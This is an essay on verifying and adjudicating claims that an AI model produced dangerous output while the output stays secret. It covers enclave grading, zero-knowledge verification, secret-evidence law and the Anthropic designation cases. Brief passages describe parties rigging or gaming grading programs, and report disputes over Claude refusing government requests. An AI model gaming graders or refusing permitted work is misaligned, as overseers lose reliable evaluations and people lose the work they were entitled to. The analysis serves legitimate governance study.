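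Hashmarks compares the hash of a reply with the hash of the answer key, which doesn't work for open-ended answers. A reply that differs from the key by one comma has a completely different hash, so a correct paraphrase is marked wrong. Hashmarks could therefore test whether a model knows the standard name of a compound, but not how much a two-page plan would help a beginner. The published questions can also be what Bostrom calls attention hazards, because they can draw attention to dangerous ideas.

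### Grading inside a sealed computer

Open-ended text needs a grader that can interpret it, and that grader could be a program. The program would run in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip uses a key that only it holds to sign a hash of the software inside. In a check called attestation, anyone can compare that hash with the hash of the software they expected.

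In the invented case, the accuser and the developer would first agree on the grading program, including its rubric and instructions. Both would check the attestation, and the accuser would send the encrypted answer to the enclave. The enclave would release a score and a signed statement linking the score to hashes of the program and the answer, and then shut down.

Either side could cheat. A developer that chose the program alone could write one that gives a 4 to any text containing a particular word, then use the scores to reconstruct the answer. If the accuser could choose the answer after seeing the program, it could try several and submit one that the program overrated. The accuser should therefore commit to the answer before seeing the program.

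In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that signs a test result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, in a secure enclave on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. In one test, an automated classifier checked the model's replies for toxicity. It flagged 2.4% of replies in the enclave and 2.6% when the uncompressed model ran on an ordinary graphics processor, so the protection did not noticeably distort the result.

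The enclave ran on general-purpose processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics processor. Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which should remove most of the price difference.

The same design can produce a signed record that links a model, a prompt and the reply. An accuser with such a record could prove that the developer's model wrote the disputed answer, which a commitment alone can't do. The parties could also repeat the run on several makes of enclave, so that each party could rely on the make it trusted. But a flaw in any one make could expose the answer, so each additional make adds risk.

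### What the enclave trials tested

Early trials were tiny. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old and very small model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

In March 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to test AI systems when the data, models or test questions must stay confidential, and it lists national security among the possible reasons. They plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's software for running computations on data its owners won't share. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement doesn't mention grading weapons-related outputs.

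A larger trial followed in November. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google let outsiders test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, supplied secret prompts, some about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, from a test set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

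In this trial, "double-blind" means that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. It doesn't mean that graders worked without knowing earlier scores. AVERI's staff still read the outputs, which they decrypted and graded by hand.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. In principle, an enclave's secrets are safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. AVERI accepted these conditions, but an accuser in a bitter dispute probably would not.

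Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. This suggests parties should agree on the software before a dispute, while they are still willing to cooperate.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a way to verify a model's test score without relying on a chip maker. A zkSNARK is a short mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it can hide some of the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on a public test. An extra step can also hide the individual outputs and reveal only the total. The method takes a lot of computation because a language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, and the paper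 demonstrates it only on small models.

### Can a program grade danger?

An enclave or a proof can guarantee that the agreed program ran, but somebody still has to show that the program grades well. In the FUSE comparison, an AI grader scored answers about 18 points out of 100 more harmful than human experts did, and an enclave would still have certified that those scores came from the agreed program.

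An AI grader's instructions also affect its scores, so the parties have to fix them along with the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies enclaves to AI grading of grant applications, cites a Microsoft service that does this. The service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

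One advantage of a program over a human panel is that the parties can test it beforehand on thousands of harmless or already public answers and see exactly where it disagrees with experts. A panel of three virologists would tire long before grading that many.

The enclave would probably release only a number, because the program's reasons might reveal the answer. The accused developer still wouldn't know which passage to rebut.

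### How to check a warhead without seeing it

Arms control inspectors have used a physical version of the sealed computer. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes an information barrier, a system that measures an object's radiation in secret and compares the result with an unclassified threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Inspectors see only a green or red light.

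Both sides have reason to distrust the device. The warhead's owner, the host, worries that it will record or leak the measurements. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light, and the barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides the data they would need to check.

The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to verify nuclear warheads without measuring anything secret. Their method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number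 of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have had a one-in-ten chance of leaving it uncounted.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), their paper in *Nature*, replaced the marbles with neutrons. The inspectors have a reference warhead they believe is real and want to know whether another object matches it. The host fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. The host has secretly preloaded every detector with the complement of the reference warhead's image.

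Suppose both sides agree on a total of 1,200 counts per detector, which is what a detector would show with nothing in the way. If the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 500 counts at one detector, the host preloads that detector with 700. A matching object then brings every detector to about 1,200, with random variation of about 35 counts, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake that added 650 counts there would bring the total to 1,350, well outside the random variation.

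A dishonest host could preload some detectors to match a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculated that with ten objects and a test that misses 10% of mismatches, a host using the best cheating strategy would escape detection 19% of the time. Repeating the test would reduce that chance. They also built a simple version, using aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads, and showed that it could distinguish a matching pattern from significantly altered ones.

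The weak point is the reference warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that all the objects could match one another and still be equivalent to empty containers. The inspectors need some other reason to believe the reference warhead is genuine, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile, and someone has to guard it between inspections. The review also notes that a failed test reveals part of the preload and therefore part of the secret. Even a slight misalignment could cause this, so an honest host risks exposure too.

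### Why answers have no reference warhead

The method works because two warheads of the same type are nearly identical, and the parties can agree in advance how large a difference matters. But two AI answers might be equally dangerous and share hardly a sentence, or they might differ by a single number and only one would work. Even if everyone accepted one text as a reference for "dangerous", comparing another text with it would measure similarity, not danger. Accuracy and uplift depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a step works and what the user could do without the answer.

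Checking novelty comes closest to a matching problem, because a library could serve as the reference. In the invented case, a program in an enclave could compare the secret answer with millions of public books and papers and calculate what share of its statements appears in them. That would test the developer's main claim without a new reader. But the program might miss paraphrases. Even if it matched 95% of the statements, the other 5% might be the ones that matter, and the result would not address the experts' point about beginners.

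### A sound procedure with the wrong standard

All these methods can show that somebody followed a stated procedure on stated data, but not that the procedure's standard for what counts as dangerous is right.

Suppose the accuser in the invented case commits to the answer and the rubric before anyone grades, and both sides approve an enclave and two grading programs. One program assumes the user is a biology student and gives the answer a 4, while the other assumes a specialist and gives it a 1. Both scores carry valid signatures, and neither side has tampered with anything. If the red line doesn't specify a user, the accuser will cite the 4 and the developer will cite the 1.

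If the parties committed to the rubric when they first agreed on the red line, the accuser could not switch users later. But the parties would also be committed to any flaws in the rubric. To find out whether a grade of 4 corresponds to real help, researchers would have to compare what people achieve with and without the model, as OpenAI did with biologists and students.

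## What can an accused company do when the evidence is secret?

These methods help an accused developer only if the accuser agrees to use them or a court orders the accuser to. Courts have long handled secret evidence, mostly in cases about spies, terrorism suspects and foreign investors, but the closest precedent for a dispute over a dangerous AI answer is a case about a magazine article.

### A judge grades a magazine article

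In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued to stop publication.

The government argued that Morland had brought together concepts that nobody could find together in public, and that they would help other countries build the bomb. It did not need to show that every fact in the article was secret. Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. In the terms used for AI outputs, he was judging uplift for a particular user. He weighed the damage to press freedom from wrongly silencing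 the magazine against the risk that wrongly letting it publish would contribute to a nuclear war. In March he granted a preliminary injunction.

The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the government's secret statements. Morland and the editors declined clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish, so their lawyers could not discuss the secret evidence with them.

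The government's scientists included Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first atomic bombs. For the magazine, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that a specialist could work out the main idea from public sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at a government laboratory, already had a clearance, so he could read the government's technical case, and he disputed much of it in a secret statement. The magazine therefore had an expert who could answer the secret evidence point by point, which the developer in the invented case lacks.

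The developer's argument about the library also came up in the real case. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

The case ended because the secret got out. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article. Morland later printed a correction of at least one error in the article that the court had kept from the public.

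No higher court decided whether the article was dangerous, or how a judge should choose between physicists who disagree. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes would favour the accuser in almost any dispute about a catastrophic weapon, because a possible disaster will usually look worse than a delay. It also makes expert rebuttal less useful, because an expert can cast doubt on the danger without ruling it out.

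### Substitutes for secret evidence in criminal trials

If prosecutors charged a developer with a crime, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 would govern the secret evidence. Congress passed the Act partly in response to "graymail". The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* describes this as a defendant's attempt to introduce loosely related secrets so that prosecutors drop the case. But secret material may also be important to an honest defence, and excluding it could violate the defendant's constitutional rights.

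Under the Act, a judge settles these questions before the trial. The government can ask to delete passages, replace a document with a summary, or admit the facts the document would tend to prove. At trial, a substitute must leave the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. If the government still refuses to disclose evidence the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty, such as deciding a disputed point against the government.

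In the invented case, whether a summary was good enough would depend on what the developer disputed. A general description might be enough for the developer's experts to argue about what a beginner could do with the answer, but they would need the specific passages to find it in a library book. A judge who took the statutory test seriously should therefore be slow to accept a summary when the dispute is about novelty.

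A technical expert can read the secret evidence under this system if the government grants the expert a security clearance and the judge's protective order allows it. This helped Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist charged in 1999 with mishandling nuclear weapons data. At a bail hearing, a senior weapons scientist testified for the government that the files could change the global strategic balance. In August 2000 John Richter, a retired weapons designer, testified for the defence that 99% of the information was already public. The following month, Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts and the government dropped the rest. Richter's testimony doesn't fully explain this outcome, because other problems, including an FBI agent's inaccurate testimony, had also weakened the prosecution. But Lee's lawyers could hardly have challenged the "dangerous" grade without someone who had designed weapons.

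A judge may still let the government explain in private why it wants to withhold something, and the defence's expert may never learn that the material exists. The government also decides which experts get clearances. Court staff who handle the material need clearances too, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, so even a trial increases the number of people who see it.

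The public may see less of the evidence than the jury. In *U.S. v. Rosen*, a prosecution of two lobbyists, Ellis (2007) rejected the government's plan to show much of the classified evidence only to the trial's participants, which he thought would in effect close the trial to the public.

The Act covers only criminal cases. In a civil case, such as a developer's lawsuit against an agency, the government can claim the state secrets privilege. If the claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence, so no expert reads it, and a developer that needed it may lose. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a case about a bomber crash, without reading the accident report that the government was withholding. The report, made public decades later, described faults with the aircraft and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

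### The British special advocate

British courts more often let the judge rely on closed evidence and appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who challenges it on the accused party's behalf in closed hearings. The advocate can talk freely to the accused before reading the closed evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to communicate about the case, and the government can object. Parliament created the role for immigration cases in 1997 and extended closed hearings to civil cases generally in 2013.

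In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. It held that a special advocate could make up for secrecy only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. The court ruled against Britain in four of the detainees' cases. The government had accused two of the four of raising money for terrorists. They could see evidence that money had moved, but not the evidence connecting it to terrorism.

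The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed that ruling a few months later in *AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. The judges held that the government must tell the suspect the gist of the allegations, even if it considers the gist too sensitive to reveal. The detailed evidence and its sources can remain secret. If the government won't provide the gist, it can't rely on that part of its case.

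In the invented case, "your model produced a dangerous answer" would be a poor gist to give the developer. A better one would be "the experts thought a biology student could not have found the same material in a library within a month." The developer could test that claim with students and librarians without seeing the answer.

The right to a gist has limits. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer claimed discrimination after he lost his security clearance following the arrest of relatives in a terrorism investigation. The Supreme Court held by eight to one that he had no automatic right to a gist, since he was seeking damages and the state was not restricting his liberty. Lord Kerr dissented because he thought a party who doesn't know the case against him can't have a fair trial.

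A sanctioned company falls somewhere between these cases. The English Court of Appeal decided in 2010 that Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial markets, was entitled to a gist. A government order that stopped a developer from selling its main product would have similar effects. A decision not to buy the product would be closer to *Tariq*.

The rules allow special advocates to call witnesses, so an expert could in principle read a closed AI answer. But the advocates told the government in 2011 that they could not call evidence in practice. They would have to find a suitable cleared expert who was not working for the government, and that might be impossible in a small field like weapons chemistry.

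### What the European Union's courts require

The EU's Court of Justice puts more weight on the accuser's duty to prove its case. In *Kadi II* (2013), the EU had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets after the United Nations listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The court ruled that the EU authority had to give him its reasons and, if he challenged them, prove that at least one was well founded and enough to justify the decision. He did not have to prove the reasons false.

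If the authority withholds evidence even from the judges, they must decide on the disclosed material alone. If it shows them the evidence but has good security reasons to keep it from the accused, they can consider a summary and decide how far to trust evidence that the accused could not respond to. Kadi won because the EU had not backed up its allegations after he responded to them in detail. Under this approach, a court could give little weight to a score of 3.3 if the accuser refused to show anyone the AI's answer.

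In *ZZ* (2013), about a French-Algerian man whom Britain had excluded on security grounds, the same court held that he must at least be told the essence of the reasons. It allowed more secrecy for the evidence itself, because disclosing it might endanger people or reveal how the security services work. For an AI output, the reasons would include which user the experts had in mind and whether they objected to its accuracy, novelty or uplift, while the text of the output would count as evidence.

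| Procedure | What the accused learns | Can a technical expert for the accused read the secret evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| US criminal trial | The evidence, or a substitute that the judge accepts | Yes, if cleared, except for what the judge lets the government withhold |
| US state secrets privilege | Usually nothing about the protected evidence | No |
| UK closed hearing | A gist, if the consequences are serious enough | Only if the special advocate can find and call a cleared expert |
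| EU court | At least the essence of the reasons | Not normally, though the court can commission its own expert report |

### What American companies may see

An AI developer is more likely to face an agency's order than a criminal charge. The main US precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used. CFIUS, a committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell.

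The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed how the President had reached his security judgement, but not the judgement itself. It held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence before losing its property. Any engineer Ralls hired could read the unclassified evidence without a clearance. The ruling did not give anyone on Ralls's side a right to the classified evidence or to a summary of it.

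In August 2026 the same court applied these requirements to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Garcia (2026) wrote for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that a general appeal to national security did not justify withholding the evidence until after the decision. The Pentagon had argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia replied that the Pentagon had not explained how a warning would let Hesai do so, as a publicly traded company that already knew of the Pentagon's interest.

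The Pentagon also argued that the lack of notice did no harm, because Hesai had not said what new evidence it would have offered. The court refused to assume that a reply would have changed nothing. That rule is sensible for technical disputes, because a company can't know which expert to ask until it has read the claim against it.

### Two courts read the same dispute differently

A few months before the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon about how the military could use its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

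On 4 March, Anthropic received a notice that its products presented a risk and that action was necessary. The notice, as quoted in Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit, stated this in the language of the statute. Anthropic did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the fullest explanation of the other designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might switch off its models or alter their behaviour during a military operation, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only through the lawsuit.

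Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work then explained in sworn statements that a model does not change after the Pentagon installs it, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new model before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked.

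On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She saw no sign that secrecy had prevented earlier notice, since the government had filed its whole record on the court's public docket. The case therefore doesn't show how a court would treat a classified AI answer, though it does show how quickly a company's specialists can refute a technical claim once they can read it.

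The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on the second designation, upholding it on 25 September by two votes to one. By then the government had also abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government models after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory send updates.

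| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's power over the model | None after installation, and the Pentagon tests each model first | It can build in restrictions through training |
| Need for notice before the decision | Yes, because the government showed no urgency | No, because the matter was urgent and notice followed promptly |
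| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic may be unable to alter an installed model and still have trained it earlier to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the D.C. Circuit's majority treated that training as a way to "manipulate" the product, even without bad intent. Under that reading of the law, Anthropic's rebuttal about installed models no longer decided the case, so a developer can be right about what its model does and still lose.

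The majority cited times when Claude had refused government requests, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But Lin had found that one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved an ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly built safety limits into its product.

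On procedure, the majority accepted that the Pentagon had to act urgently, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also thought that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's objection that this conflicts with the court's due process precedents. The objection looks strong because the same court had refused to make that kind of assumption in *Hesai* only five weeks earlier. The government can reply that Hesai's case involved no comparable emergency, but the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage.

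On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in California does not let defence contractors use Claude freely in their Pentagon work.

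### Export controls leave less room to sue

A company facing an export order, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, has fewer legal options. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or lacks a reasonable explanation, and Lin relied on it for part of her ruling. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from that kind of review.

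A developer could still argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution, and cite *Ralls* and *Hesai* to demand the unclassified evidence. It could also argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers, because the law may not cover remote access to an AI model. A judge could rule on either argument without deciding whether the model's output was dangerous. The developer has more protection if the department seeks a civil fine, because the 2018 law requires notice and a formal hearing first. A company that complies with an order to stop selling may therefore get less of a hearing than one that disobeys and faces a penalty.

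### The European Union's procedure for AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a procedure made for this kind of dispute. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sets extra duties for the most capable ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

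The Commission first asks the developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint experts to test it. These experts must have technical expertise and be independent of AI developers.

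If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must normally give the developer the exact grounds and at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

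Unlike the American procedure, this one lets the developer answer a draft finding before it becomes final. If the preliminary findings showed that the experts had imagined a beginner with a laboratory, the developer could send its own data on what such people achieve without the model. But the Act itself doesn't require a second panel, and the Commission appoints the experts, brings the case and imposes the fine.

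The developer can read the disputed answers only if it has access to them in the Commission's file. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file, within the limits of legitimate confidentiality. The AI Act protects trade secrets and security interests, and leaves the detailed safeguards for these proceedings to implementing rules. The Commission's rules under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, offer a useful model. They let the accused company name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who may read confidential documents but may not share them with the company.

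Under such an arrangement, a chemist chosen by the developer could read the answer and the graders' reasons, then write a reply that left out the dangerous details. But the Commission designed those rules to protect business secrets, and a leaked weapon design would do a different kind of damage. If a national government had supplied the question from its classified files, the chemist might also need a security clearance.

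### A lawyer who cannot ask a chemist

Critics usually complain that special advocates can't take instructions on closed evidence. This does more damage in a technical case than in an ordinary one. If a secret report places a suspect in Leeds on a certain date, a good lawyer may find contradictions in it without help, or may already have asked where the suspect was that month. A lawyer reading the AI's answer is unlikely to notice that its third step appears in a common textbook, or that its fifth step would fail. The developer's chemists would notice, but the advocate can't show them either step.

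The government replies that a question can reveal the secret. If the advocate asks the developer whether a particular reaction is in the public literature, the developer learns which reaction worried the experts, and so does anyone who obtains the message. The government can sometimes disclose the substance of an informant's report and hide the source, but disclosing the substance of a dangerous answer would itself cause the harm.

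That reply is convincing for the hazardous passages, but not for harmless facts about the grading, such as which user the experts imagined. It also depends on the developer not already having the answer. If the test ran on the developer's own servers and the developer kept the records, its staff may be able to find the answer once they know the date. The government would then be protecting only its reasons and its knowledge of weapons.

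A court could meet most of the complaint by giving the special advocate a cleared expert who has no stake in the result. The government's reply doesn't apply, since nothing goes back to the developer. One more person would see the evidence, but the expert would probably help a lot when neither the judge nor the advocate can assess the chemistry. Kidder played much the same role for *The Progressive*. He didn't change the outcome, but he gave the court a competent answer to the government's secret case.

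The developer's own experts could also help, if the questions were broad enough to tell the developer little it didn't know. In the invented case, the judge could let the advocate ask the developer for a list of every textbook and review article it considers relevant to a whole field. The cleared expert could then search those works for the disputed passage.

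## What can an accused state do when the evidence is secret?

A state accused of crossing a red line usually can't find a court with power over its accuser, whereas a company that disputes an agency's order usually can. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between countries, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but each of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the two leading AI powers can block sanctions against themselves.

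Each government decides for itself whom to believe, often on evidence from a rival's spies. Suppose that in the invented case the model belongs to a government laboratory, and a rival intelligence service obtains the answer and tells other governments that its three experts scored it 3, 3 and 4. The accused state could argue about the library, as the developer did, but it would probably begin by denying that its model wrote the answer. It has its own cleared experts, and nobody can easily force it to open its laboratory. But every refusal to cooperate makes it look guilty, even if it is protecting secrets unrelated to the charge.

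### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, spent about ten years on an accusation of this kind. In 2005 it learned of documents about Iran that the United States had supplied. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, totalling more than a thousand pages. They seemed to show Iranian work on processing uranium, testing high explosives and fitting a new payload into a missile, which the agency called the "alleged studies". Other governments had good reason to be careful, because the United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

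In early 2008 the agency showed Iran electronic versions of the documents but gave it no copies. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, ElBaradei told the board that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to pass on copies. According to Iran's account in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, the agency gave Iran a list of the documents, but Washington refused permission for anything more.

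The reason may have been mainly to protect a person rather than nuclear secrets. An unnamed American source told a journalist writing for Common Dreams (2008) that Iranian security officers might recognise the handwriting on one letter and identify its writer. The journalist doubted the case against Iran, and nobody has confirmed the story. But an AI's answer would raise the same worry, because its exact text and time could lead the accused state to the account that asked the question, and from there to the spy.

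Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page paper. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Iran confirmed that some of the information was true but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", mostly because of flaws in their form and format. It said it needed copies to prove this. It also objected that a full answer would reveal secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles.

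The agency regretted that it couldn't provide copies, but it considered the documents too detailed to ignore. It asked Iran to mark which parts were true and which were invented, and to provide records and people who could show that the work had no nuclear purpose. It also offered to discuss how to protect Iran's military secrets. The agency told its board that it had not detected any use of nuclear material in the alleged studies.

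Iran was right that viewing a document on a screen is not enough to expose a forgery. An examiner needs the file, with its dates, fonts and stamps, and time to compare it with genuine papers. But Iran didn't need copies to explain what its own explosives tests were for. It also weakened its case by exaggerating. *IAEA urges Iran to come clean on alleged nuke warhead studies* (AFP, in Space Daily, 2008) reports Tehran's protest that it had seen no evidence at all, although the agency had by then shown it the electronic versions.

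ElBaradei agreed with Iran about the copies and, in another statement to the board, called on the countries that had supplied documents to let the agency share them. At Iran's request, the IAEA also circulated an Iranian reply to every member state, so other governments could read the defence in Iran's own words, although the agency could not circulate the evidence.

Iran bore the burden of proof, whereas in *Kadi II* the EU had to prove its reasons once the accused man challenged them. The IAEA warned that unless Iran became more open, the agency could give no credible assurance that Iran had no hidden nuclear activities. That is a heavy demand on a state that can't keep a copy of the evidence. The best argument for it is that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for many years, and the Security Council had ordered it to cooperate.

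### How much did other sources add?

By 2011 the agency had much more evidence. It had met several times with the country that supplied the documents, to question it about its forensic work and underlying sources. More than ten states had provided information, including financial records and details of purchases and foreign travel. The agency had also done its own work, including interviewing a foreign explosives expert and confirming by three separate routes that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. It judged the information to be "overall, credible".

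The number of states adds only limited support, because intelligence services share material and may all have relied on a few original sources, much as graders can share the same mistake. The agency described its sources as independent, but outsiders couldn't check this. The agency's own interviews and Iran's partial admissions are more persuasive, since neither came from a rival's intelligence service.

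Common Dreams (2009) reported a fierce dispute between two departments of the agency over whether the documents were genuine. Some officials wanted the agency to state plainly that it couldn't vouch for them. The journalist was critical of the case, but the report still matters when reading the phrase "overall, credible", because a single agreed phrase doesn't show how many of the experts had doubts.

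After the 2011 report, an Iranian reply in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* argued that the American evidence was only an electronic file and that no original had ever existed. This objection would be even harder to rebut in a dispute about AI, because a model's answer begins as an electronic file and there is no paper or ink for an examiner to test. A signed record from a secure enclave could prove which model wrote the answer, but a spy is unlikely to have one.

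In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, which was more than Iran had admitted. It found that the work had gone no further than feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, with no credible sign of it after 2009. For most of those ten years, Iran was also under UN sanctions, mainly over its uranium enrichment.

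### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. It also poisoned a police officer, Nicholas Bailey. Britain identified the chemical as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia.

Britain then asked the OPCW, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, to check the identification. OPCW staff collected their own samples, took portions of the British ones, and had designated laboratories analyse them all. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), dated 12 April, confirmed the British result and found that the chemical was very pure. The public summary left out the chemical's name and structure, which appear in a classified report open to the treaty's member states. Britain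 had asked for this arrangement, according to the OPCW's *Salisbury incident*.

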